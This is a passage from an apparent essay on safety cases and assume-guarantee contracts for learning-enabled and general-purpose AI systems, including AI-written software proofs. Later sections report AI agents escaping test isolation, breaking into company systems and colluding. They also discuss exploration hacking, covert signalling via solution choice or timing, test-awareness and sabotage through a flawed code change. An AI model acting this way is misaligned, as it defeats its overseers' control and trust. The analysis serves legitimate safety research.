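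After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the Markov chain model, the probability of ten rejections in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million, because every picture is treated as an independent draw. But successive pictures show nearly the same tarmac in the same light, so the guard will probably reject several in a row much more often than the model predicts. The network's errors may persist from one picture to the next for the same reason, which the model also leaves out.

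The table also gives a probability of zero to any error that the data set does not contain. For example, the network never placed the aircraft right of the line in the 398 images taken from far to the left, but the true error rate could still be as high as 0.75%, at 95% confidence. For positions nearer the line, the table lists eight cases where the network mistook left for right of the line, although Păsăreanu and colleagues write that it does not make this mistake.

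They state openly that the analysis assumes representative test images and a fixed distribution of images in service. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, showed how much depends on this. They divided the images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91% in bright light and 54% in the dark. They then calculated the probability of straying too far from the centre line during two stretches of 20 steps each. The aircraft starts on the line, pointing straight ahead, with a probability of at least 90%, and the figures are for the worst such start:

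| Light in the two stretches | Probability of failure |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| One table for all images | 30.7% |

A safety case based on a single table would overstate the risk in bright light tenfold and understate the risk in the dark by almost half. The failure probabilities from 2023 are therefore mainly of historical interest, although the method is still in use. The accuracy figures describe one experimental network, not what perception networks can do today.

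Watson and colleagues also derived a rule for journeys where the changes in light aren't known in advance. The rule requires a condition on the aircraft's starting position that still holds at the end of every stretch. If each kind of stretch then fails with a probability of at most ε, a journey of *k* stretches in any order fails with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)*ᵏ*. For ten stretches at 1% each, the bound is 9.6%. Experts still have to list the kinds of light and supply images of each. Neither table covers glare from a wet taxiway.

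Other recent work uses measured errors to calculate a bound that can be used in an ordinary proof. For example, *conformal prediction* can take 999 measured errors and use the 990th smallest as the bound. A new error from the same source then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding the bound. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) lets the bound vary with the system's state, because a network can be much more accurate in some states than in others. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) searches automatically for the best way to divide the states, and obtains less conservative results than earlier methods in two case studies. The condition that new errors come from the same source relies on the same informal claim as before, that future images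 will resemble the data.

### What retraining reopens

Suppose Boeing's developers retrain TaxiNet on more dark images. The controller's proof refers to the perception contract, not the network's weights, so it remains valid. But the evidence that the network meets the contract came from tests of the old weights, and retraining can change the output for any image, including images that the old network handled correctly. After editing one function of an ordinary program, engineers can often show that the rest behaves as before, but they generally can't do this for a retrained network. They therefore need new evidence that the network will meet its contract on future images, even if it is better on average.

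How much work this causes depends on the method:

- **Perception contract:** Engineers test the new network against the old contract. If it passes, the controller's proof still applies. If the new errors fall outside the learned formula, they have to learn another contract and verify it against the invariant.
- **Weakest assumption:** The assumption and the monitor stay the same, because neither depends on the weights. Engineers have to measure again how often the monitor would abort.
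- **Table of errors:** They have to measure every entry again and recalculate the probability of failure. They must also replace the guard, because its rules refer to individual neurons, which may respond to different features after retraining.

Old test images may also be less useful for testing a new network. If developers train it on the images that the old network got wrong, those images no longer show how it performs on unfamiliar input. The new network also steers the aircraft differently, so the camera takes pictures from different positions, and an error rate averaged over the old positions may no longer apply.

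As with the software reused on Ariane 5, the claim can also become false when only the environment changes, for instance when the aircraft moves to an airport with different markings.

### What is missing for foundation models

TaxiNet has only two outputs, and engineers can measure the true value of both. A *foundation model*, a large network that developers train on broad data and adapt to many tasks, might instead describe a whole street scene in words. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), an agenda, proposes contracts for the model's interface instead of a proof about the whole model. Along with a finding such as "pedestrian", the model should output where and when the finding is valid, how uncertain it is, and under what conditions such findings are reliable. It should also be able to answer "unknown".

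They identify several gaps:

- **Specifications:** "Maintain a safe distance" has no precise meaning until someone specifies the context. Foundation models can propose formal versions, but something other than the model has to check them.
- **Translation:** If a pedestrian is missing from the scene description, later reasoning can be formally correct and still wrong about the street. Researchers lack a theory of which properties survive the translation from images to symbols.
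- **Composition:** Assume-guarantee reasoning needs stronger theory for probabilistic perception, including how uncertainty passes from one component to the next.
- **Updates:** If a new model meets the same contracts, engineers should not have to verify the whole system again. Zheng and colleagues still count working out which evidence survives an update among the open research problems.

The translation gap looks like the hardest to close. All three methods compare an estimate with a true state, or at least assume a short list of possible outputs. People can measure a distance to the centre line, but they may disagree about which details a correct description of a street must include. For now, the methods suit systems in which developers restrict the model's influence to a few measurable quantities. Zheng and colleagues likewise want a simpler, verified controller to take over when a monitor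 finds that the model's assumptions no longer hold. They regard verifying unrestricted general-purpose models as a long-term challenge, but don't think safe use of such systems has to wait for it.

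## What do machine-written proofs of real software still assume?

Foundation models are hard to verify, but they can write proofs about ordinary programs, and a proof checker can confirm those proofs, so nobody has to trust the model. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic and the start-up Theorem applied Anthropic's language model Claude to the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude proved security properties of this code and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

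### From a fuzz test to a theorem

A *fuzz test* feeds a program many generated inputs and records whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source libraries. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that takes a string of bytes, such as the contents of a file, and passes it to the library.

Fuzzing can cover only very short inputs completely. At a million inputs a second, a computer would get through every 4-byte input in about 72 minutes, but it would need more than half a million years for every 8-byte input. Anthropic and Theorem therefore replaced the repeated runs with a statement about all inputs up to a size limit:

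For every string of bytes *b* under 64 MB, the program exits normally when it runs on *b*.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions, which are conditions that programmers write into the code to stop the program when they are false. The method has four steps:

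1. Compile the entry point and the library into a program for RISC-V, a family of processors with a fairly simple instruction set.
2. Model the processor and the Linux operating system mathematically, so that the effect of each instruction follows by logic.
3. Convert the expected outcome of the fuzz test into a formal property of the compiled program.
4. Have Claude write a proof, which the core of the proof checker Rocq then accepts or rejects.

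The work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines in total, or some 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours every working day, would take about 25 years, but nobody has to because Rocq checks every line.

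The proof work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs are the best evidence that the proofs add something to the tests. Claude wrote patches for bugs it found, but a proof about a patched program doesn't cover the older version a user may have installed. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes and the specifications for programs that Claude couldn't prove correct.

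Starting from fuzz tests also saved most of the work of writing specifications, since almost nobody wants a library to crash. But the resulting guarantee is weak. A library that misreads every date in a file can satisfy it, as long as it exits normally and no assertion checks the dates. Claude proved a stronger guarantee for the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a compression format, by showing that it conforms to the published standard, RFC 1950. That result still assumes that the formal version of the standard matches the English one, which somebody has to check.

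### The conditions as a contract

Written as a contract, each of the 239 results looks roughly like this:

- **Component:** one particular RISC-V program, statically linked, that starts at one entry point.
- **Assumption:** the input is under 64 MB, the processor and Linux behave as modelled, the program runs in a single thread, and it has the fixed amount of memory that the model allows.
- **Guarantee:** the program exits normally.

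*Static linking* copies all the library code a program uses into the program file. With *dynamic linking*, the operating system loads shared libraries when the program starts, so the code that runs depends on what is installed on the machine. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes Anthropic and Theorem acknowledging that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors. Most people also link them dynamically against glibc, the usual collection of basic C functions on Linux. The proofs cover programs linked against musl, a simpler alternative.

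Most users therefore run a different component from the one in the theorem. On Ariane 5, engineers kept the component and changed its environment. A company that uses one of the libraries on an x86 web server changes both, and its safety case would need claims such as these:

| Condition in the proof | Claim about the server | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The specified RISC-V program | The x86 program also exits normally on every input under 64 MB | A new proof for x86; failing that, the same source version, a review of code that depends on the processor, and fuzz tests on x86 |
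| One thread | No thread changes data that another thread is using in the library | A list of the library's shared variables, a review of the server's calls, and tests with a tool that detects conflicting access |
| Fixed memory budget | The library always gets as much memory as in the model, or exits cleanly without it | Memory reserved for the library, or tests that refuse each of its memory requests in turn |

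The first claim is the hardest to support without a new proof, because the same source code can behave differently on two processors. In C, for instance, a `char` variable normally ranges from 0 to 255 on RISC-V Linux and from −128 to 127 on x86 Linux. Suppose a library uses such a variable as an index into a table of 256 entries. On RISC-V every lookup is safe, but on x86 the byte 200 becomes −56 and the program reads memory outside the table. The x86 program could therefore crash even though the RISC-V proof would be correct.

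The limit on input size is much easier to enforce. The server can count the bytes and reject anything of 64 MB or more, which discharges the assumption as long as the check works. If a file arrives in pieces, the server has to count the total, because a 100 MB file sent in 1 MB pieces would pass a check on each piece.

The choice of entry point is easy to overlook. A fuzz test covers only the calls that its author wrote, so if the server switches on an option that the test leaves off, or calls the library's functions in another order, it may run code that the theorem doesn't cover. Accord's proofs for C libraries address this with a protocol of permitted calls.

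### A proof for a more common processor

Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, Leip reported a proof by the security company Zellic and its partner V12 about an x86 program statically linked with glibc. The proof covers the program's whole run, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

Even for a plain C program, glibc on x86 tends to execute about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V before reaching the program's own code. One function the program calls, which compares two pieces of text, has 14 instructions in musl on RISC-V. The version in the x86 proof has 316, because glibc contains several versions optimised for different processors and picks one when the program starts.

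The new proof removes the assumption that the user has a RISC-V processor, but adds others. Leip assumes, among other things, that:

- the processor matches the one in the team's development machine
- the kernel never refuses two kinds of request for memory
- nothing outside the program interferes with it
- nobody has changed glibc's settings

The first assumption matters because glibc could pick a different version of a function on another x86 processor, and that version would need its own proof. A company could make sure the last assumption holds by adding a line to the script that starts the program. The proof is also limited to a single thread and static linking, so it doesn't yet cover how most people run these libraries.

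One of the vacuity checks is needed because the theorem specifies how a run ends only if the run reaches the program's own code. A run may instead crash or get stuck during glibc's start-up, and then the theorem only limits what the program can do, such as what it may print. Running the program once and seeing it reach its own code is enough to show that the main part of the guarantee isn't vacuous.

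Both projects prove properties of machine code rather than source code. Leip argues that this leaves less to trust, because a proof about source code relies on the compiler and a model of machine code should be simpler than a model of a programming language. However, a proof about source code can carry over to another processor if the compiler there is correct. A proof about machine code covers only one compiled program, so it has to be redone after every update, new compiler setting or change of processor. Redoing proofs this often was impractical when each took experts years, but it may be practical when a language model can write hundreds in a few weeks.

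### Where the trust goes

The British government's research agency ARIA has reorganised a programme around this change. It published the original thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. The plan was to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable "gatekeepers". Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, from May 2026, gives two reasons for changing course:

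- AI progressed faster than ARIA had expected. The agency therefore moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to tools for modelling and proof.
- Timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Ammann, who directs the programme, writes that as proofs scale up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". One strand of the programme therefore seeks ways to help people audit both. Its tools should show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and direct them to the decisions that most need their attention. Other tools would check during operation whether a system's observations still fit the mathematical model of its environment, as a runtime monitor does for a contract.

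Another strand concerns how a regulator who receives a vendor's proof can know that it applies to the vendor's actual system. For a machine-code proof, the vendor can publish a digital fingerprint of the exact program file, and the regulator can check the installed file against it. This check would reveal that an x86 server isn't running the RISC-V program from Anthropic's proofs, but not that the server uses several threads.

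If Claude writes a faulty proof, Rocq rejects it, however persuasive it looks. But if a model auditing an argument leaves a hidden assumption off its list, no checker catches the omission. Ammann says the programme doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but concedes that how much they can help still depends on how reliable and well aligned they are. Their reliability and alignment matter most when they do this auditing.

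### More assumptions discharged, or more to review?

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to bring formal verification into ordinary software engineering. Even makers of medical devices and aircraft rarely used it, which Kleppmann attributed to the difficulty of writing the proofs. Less than a year later, Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, wrote that the prediction had come true. Keles is optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence from hearing that someone has formally verified a system, because people use the term to mean many different things and such systems can still have bugs.

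The case for optimism is that engineers can now prove many conditions that they used to assume and had to argue for in a safety case. If proofs had taken less effort, Altran's engineers could have tried to prove that each C function behaves as the SPARK code requires, instead of relying on tests, reviews and coding rules. A proof about machine code doesn't need to assume that the compiler is correct.

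Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, are more cautious. They discuss a developer at Anthropic who had a model formalise a software package and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. They accept that the bugs were real but say such a run doesn't settle whether the code is correct. In their view, the bottleneck has moved to writing specifications, building models and choosing assumptions. Their employer sells verification services, so it benefits if customers believe this work still needs experts. But the x86 proof supports their view, since it required choosing what to assume about the processor, the kernel and the settings.

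Whether reviewers can keep up depends on how many proofs share an assumption. All 239 of Anthropic's proofs can rely on the same models of RISC-V and Linux, so experts need to review those models only once, though an error in them could undermine all 239 proofs. The entry points need separate reviews. At the pace of Accord's human reviews, 123 libraries would take about 20 to 980 hours, which is a lot of work but feasible.

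The claims about threads and memory take more work to check because they depend on how each user runs the library. If a thousand companies each use ten of the libraries, there are 10,000 combinations to examine, and no proof about a library can settle them in advance. Software could do some of the checking, for example by rejecting oversized inputs or by proving that a server never shares the library's data between threads. The companies have to do the rest, and they may know only that the library is "verified".

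*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, is useful for sorting the remaining assumptions. It distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and warns of a gap between each of these and the next. Machine-written proofs mainly close the gap between specification and implementation. They can also discharge assumptions about other software, because software can be described exactly. So the optimists are probably right about assumptions concerning other software, and the sceptics about those concerning what people want and how the physical world behaves.

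## Can contracts support a safety case for a general-purpose AI system?

A general-purpose AI system affects people and the physical world, which proofs about software leave to assumptions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed bringing these into the proof as well, an idea that ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme also started from. Their approach adds three things to an AI system:

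- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on a probability, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

In contract terms, the world model is the assumption *A*, the specification is the guarantee *G*, and the verifier shows that the system satisfies *G* whenever *A* holds. Dalrymple and colleagues require the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where possible, to allow too much rather than too little. The environment claim in the safety case is then that the model excludes nothing relevant that happens in the real world. In the braking car example, the three bounds served as a very small world model.

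Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Each level leaves a different claim to argue:

| Level | World model | What the safety case still has to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, because the assumptions are implicit in the training data | Assumptions that nobody has listed |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | The simulator is right in situations nobody has tested |
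| 2 | Machine-learned models of cause and effect, tested against human-made ones | The tests cover the relevant cases |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | The experts noticed every important omission |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | The system stays where those laws are accurate |
| 5 | None, because the specification holds in every possible world | Nothing about the environment |

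Engineers can write models by hand for some aircraft and car controllers, but Dalrymple and colleagues expect machine learning will have to produce much of the model for a system that deals with people or the economy.

They also suggest a way to account for doubt about the model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε in each step, a proof that covers *n* steps supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system stays safe. With ε at 0.1%, this bound is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The formula requires the probability of error at each step to be at most ε given that the model has been right so far. If analysts know only the average failure rate of each step, they have to add up the failure probabilities, and the bound for 1,000 steps is zero.

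### Can anyone model enough of the world?

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, argues that its guarantees will apply only to simplified and uncertain models of the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) quotes one of his examples, the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. Dickson also thinks that a proof about the physical world would need detailed data on initial conditions.

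Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A limit such as "the temperature stays below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows the temperature. This answers the point about starting data, and the 6 m/s² bound works in the same way. But somebody still has to show that the limit holds, and Ammann's example, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, doesn't show how to do that. The robot learned in a simulation that represents the contact between rubber and ball with three extra springs. The simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but Ammann acknowledges that it has no certified limit on its error.

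Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA-synthesis machine safe. Ammann would compare every protein in a virus with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. Because the model is cautious, the test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Dangers other than infection, such as toxins, would need another argument.

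Steve Omohundro, a third co-author, proposes something simpler in a comment on Ammann's post. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences, and the machine refuses to make anything else. This is a better contract, because the guarantee "the machine makes only listed sequences" requires no model of the human body. "Everything on the list is safe" becomes an environment claim for which the board is responsible. The proof doesn't remove Dickson's difficulty, but it makes clear that the difficulty lies in the board's biological judgement.

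Omohundro would place similar *gatekeepers* between any powerful AI and the world. The AI supplies a solution with a proof that it meets the specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof, so nobody has to analyse the AI's weights. Ammann adds that the AI could still hide a message by choosing among several correct solutions. If the proof also shows that the solution is the only correct one, the AI can only give it or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Another commenter points out that the AI could convey more through the time it takes to answer, so the argument needs an assumption about timing. The argument also covers only a small part of what people want from AI, because most reports, plans and programs have many acceptable versions.

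Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who gave the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, accuses advocates of describing narrow, well-understood domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but powerful AI in general when arguing that it is necessary. Ammann's description of the approach's scope partly supports this criticism. Ammann says it suits electrical grids and supply chains, but not chatbots or problems that depend on what individual people do. Hatfield-Dodds also finds it odd to plan for runtime monitors if you believe in the guarantee. That objection is weaker, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and a monitor can detect when the world departs from that model.

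Dalrymple and colleagues reply, more ambitiously, that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But it doesn't follow that people could use such a model in a safety case. The AI might rely on a model that nobody else can read, and it only has to predict the consequences of its own plan, while a safety case has to cover everything the AI might do.

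Dickson expected AI to help with proofs but thought modelling and specification would stay hard. The machine-written proofs of 2026 are consistent with this, since they are about software that people can describe exactly.

### A theorem about debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) theorize about how an AI system learns and don't model the outside world. They imagine a slightly superhuman research assistant inside an AI company. The safety case has to show that the assistant won't sabotage research, for instance by reporting false results.

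In debate training, two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human judge's verdict determines their rewards. Buhl and colleagues have in mind a version called *prover-estimator debate*, in which the prover breaks an argument into subclaims and the estimator assigns a probability to each. This version is meant to address *obfuscated arguments*, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a realistic amount of computing. In older versions, a dishonest debater could use such an argument to force a draw. Buhl and colleagues believe that the scoring in prover-estimator debate makes this a losing strategy.

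The safety case has four main claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which both debaters nearly always play their best strategies.
2. In such an equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a limit ε while the company uses the system.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable outcomes.

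The theory of prover-estimator debate supports the second claim under a stability condition, which requires that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities not change the conclusion's probability much. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims to be true. If each subclaim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of 90%. If each has 98.9%, the conclusion has only 33%, so an estimator that is off by one percentage point on each subclaim can't settle whether the conclusion is true. If the conclusion's probability were instead the average of the 100 probabilities, the same error would change it by only one point.

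When stability fails, the protocol gives no answer, so Buhl and colleagues need to assume stability only to show that the system is useful, not that it is safe. In contract terms, "the system answers" and "the system rarely answers wrongly" are separate guarantees, and only the first depends on the stability assumption.

The other conditions are informal. Human judges, or models that simulate them, must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up. According to Buhl and colleagues, experiments have shown that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information that the judges lack. This improvement has not carried over to set-ups where judges and debaters have much the same information. A research assistant's advantage may come more from skill than from information, so the experiments provide only limited support.

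The first claim could fail through *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids strategies that training would reward, so that training never reinforces them. For example, Bob might never use a kind of counterargument that humans would find valuable. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule this out. One of their ideas is to keep Alice fixed and train Bob further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is evidence that Alice was not holding back. But if Bob avoids the same arguments in the extra training, Alice's reward will stay high even if Alice was holding back.

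The last two claims require a *low-stakes* setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage. Let ρ be the most damage one decision can do, *k* the delay before retraining, and *T* the number of time steps. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than ρ*k*√*T*. Quadrupling the number of steps only doubles this bound, so the bound on the average loss per step falls. If a single decision could take the system out of the company's control, ρ would be too large for the bound to be useful.

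An error rate also doesn't measure how the errors are distributed. At a 1% error rate, ten of 1,000 research reports are wrong. The company can probably tolerate that if the errors are scattered at random, but the damage could be much greater if all ten reports concern the same safety test.

Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low by restricting the system's surroundings. One copy answers developers' questions but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, which limits how far the system can coordinate its actions between periods. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument for alignment from their safety case sketch. "The datacentre is offline" looks like one of the easier claims to support, because network engineers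 can check it without understanding the AI.

### Tests that were not isolated

In 2026, people got this claim wrong too. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into companies' systems. In both cases, the developers had relied on the assumption that nothing a model did during a test could affect real systems outside it, and that assumption failed in two different ways.

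Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes four cases in which the company had told its models that they were in a simulation. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, so the assumption was false before the models did anything. As on Ariane 5, people relied on a claim about the environment without adequately checking that it was true of the actual one. Trying to reach an outside address from the test machines would probably have exposed the connection. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, so a safety case could not have relied on them to stop on their own.

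OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models circumvented measures meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Checking the isolation once at the start would not have been enough, because the models themselves could make the assumption of isolation false, much as the robot in the six-cell maze did with its own assumption by parking in the obstacle's corner.

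To repair this, developers can move isolation out of the assumption of the test and make it the guarantee of a separate component:

- **Assumption:** The hardware works, the configuration is the one that engineers verified, and nobody adds another connection.
- **Guarantee:** Whatever program runs inside, data leaves only through the approved channel.

The contract applies to "whatever program", so it holds for any model, aligned or not. This is Level 5 in Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking with respect to the AI's behaviour, but not the hardware. The configuration check addresses the kind of failure Anthropic had, and a proof of the guarantee would address the kind OpenAI had, as long as the model cannot change anything listed in the assumption.

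### Where does the system end?

Long (2026), a doctoral student among the safety researchers at York, argues in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that applying established safety methods to highly capable AI runs into unsolved scientific problems in *agent foundations*, the theoretical study of how intelligent agents work. Long starts with the boundary between a system and its environment. Developers who draw it too tightly leave some of the risks they are responsible for unaddressed, while those who draw it too widely have to answer for risks they can't control. Engineers then usually limit the safety case further, to an operational design domain and to intended use, excluding attacks.

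All of these steps are harder for an AI agent than for a braking program. Suppose an agent rents a server and starts a program on it. If the system boundary encloses only the model, this program belongs to the environment, even though the model wrote it. Nobody can list what is inside a boundary that encloses everything the model might create. A braking program has a fixed set of output signals, so its developers never face this choice. Developers of AI agents can avoid it only by restricting what the agent can reach.

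A list of permitted conditions also becomes outdated as people use the system. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues say that a million miles of safe driving by automated cars would be weaker evidence if people began to drive more aggressively around them. They expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations and advise developers to assume that conditions will shift.

A small failure probability gives less assurance when an attacker is searching for failures. Suppose one input in a million defeats a safeguard. A test with 10,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing all such inputs. An attacker who tries a million random inputs has a 63% chance of finding one, and an attacker who searches intelligently may need far fewer tries. In the braking example, nothing searches for the conditions under which the car fails. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for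 months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. A capable model that looks for a way out of its test environment is also an attacker, whether or not it has hostile goals.

Several AI agents can also defeat safeguards that depend on them acting separately. Hiscott and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents were communicating and collaborating before the attack on Hugging Face. So if one model monitors another, a safety case can't multiply the doubts about the two models unless it also shows that they won't cooperate.

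Contracts can describe hostile environments, because the assumption *A* can include everything an attacker might do. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people similarly, by allowing each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. Widening the set makes the environment claim easier to support but reduces the number of guarantees anyone can prove. Engineers can show that a login program rejects every wrong password, whoever types it, but they can't show that no reader will ever use a chatbot's answer to do harm, because the set always includes some behaviour that leads to harm.

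### Revising the case during training

A safety case for such a system has to change as the environment does. In a *dynamic safety case*, developers tie claims to measurements, such as the safety performance indicators used for driverless cars, and review a claim when its measurement crosses a threshold. For example, they could claim that no program inside an isolated test environment can open an unapproved connection, count such connections, and review the claim if the count rises above zero. A single connection would refute this claim, whereas the claim about the car fleet's braking allowed a small rate of exceptions.

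A count of zero connections is evidence that none occurred only if the monitor would have detected one. Engineers can test this by making connections on purpose. If the monitor detects all 300 of 300 test connections, the engineers can be 95% confident that it detects at least 99% of connections of those kinds. However, a capable model may make a kind of connection that the engineers didn't test.

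In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that put some of this into practice. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run, which trains one of the most advanced models by rewarding good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

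A detailed Chinese report, by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the guidelines divide up the work. The documentation covers alignment training, isolation and monitoring. Several of the rules turn an assumption about people into something that the company can check or enforce:

- Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument, and the training team has to respond to it.
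- The reviewers are the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert by its deadline, the run pauses automatically.
- If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing all affected runs.

The rule about alerts works especially well in a contract because a slow response stops the training. Safety then depends on staff reading alerts before they acknowledge them, but not on how fast they respond. In the San Francisco power cut, by contrast, slow answers from remote staff left Waymo's cars standing at junctions. The veto is harder to assess because everyone who holds one is a senior OpenAI manager, although the guidelines also give auditors enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

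Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether a model recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour. This affects the whole safety case, because test results support a claim about later use only if the model behaves the same way in testing and in use. TaxiNet's developers had to consider that future images might not resemble their data, but TaxiNet could not detect which images were tests.

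In November, OpenAI followed this with an account of its own safeguards, *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), OpenAI trains models in an environment without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet. A separate mechanism stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

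The 35-second limit is a guarantee with a deadline, so engineers can test it directly. The agent can still act during that time, much as the braking car covered 33 m while slowing down for its fallback mode. An agent that issues ten commands a second could issue 350 before it stopped, plus any it had issued before anybody noticed a problem. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the isolation lets those commands reach.

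### What contracts can carry today

The contracts that developers can write now concern the software and equipment around the AI:

| Component | Guarantee | What people still have to argue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Isolation software | Data leaves only through the approved channel | The configuration is correct, and nobody can bypass the software |
| Access rules | The agent can change only its own files | No other account or program gives it wider access |
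| Gatekeeper | The machine carries out only actions on a list | Those actions are safe, alone and in combination |
| Stop mechanism | Output ends within 35 seconds of the command | Somebody gives the command in time |

These guarantees are defined exactly in terms of data, files and time, so engineers can prove or test them without knowing the model's goals. The proofs about seL4 and machine code suggest that formal verification can handle much of the software, though the proofs would still depend on assumptions about the hardware and settings. The contracts also support the debate argument because they limit the harm a single decision can do, which keeps ρ small.

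Nobody can yet write a comparable contract for "the research report is honest", "the model does not manipulate its users" or "the model has no harmful goals". Each would need an exact definition that also covers unforeseen cases. Developers could use a measurable stand-in, such as how often judges approve of the answers, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a stand-in that tracks harm well in normal use may stop doing so once a system optimises for it. Buhl and colleagues ask only whether the model gives up rewards in training, which avoids the need to define hidden goals, but their argument still relies on human judges to recognise correct answers.

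An agent can therefore do harm while every contract around it holds. Suppose its access rules let it propose changes to a program but not install them. It proposes a change with a subtle security flaw, a human reviewer approves it, and the company installs it. The isolation software, the access rules and the gatekeeper have all met their guarantees. The safety case now depends on whether the reviewer could have recognised the flaw, and the reviewer may well have been unable to if the agent is the better programmer.
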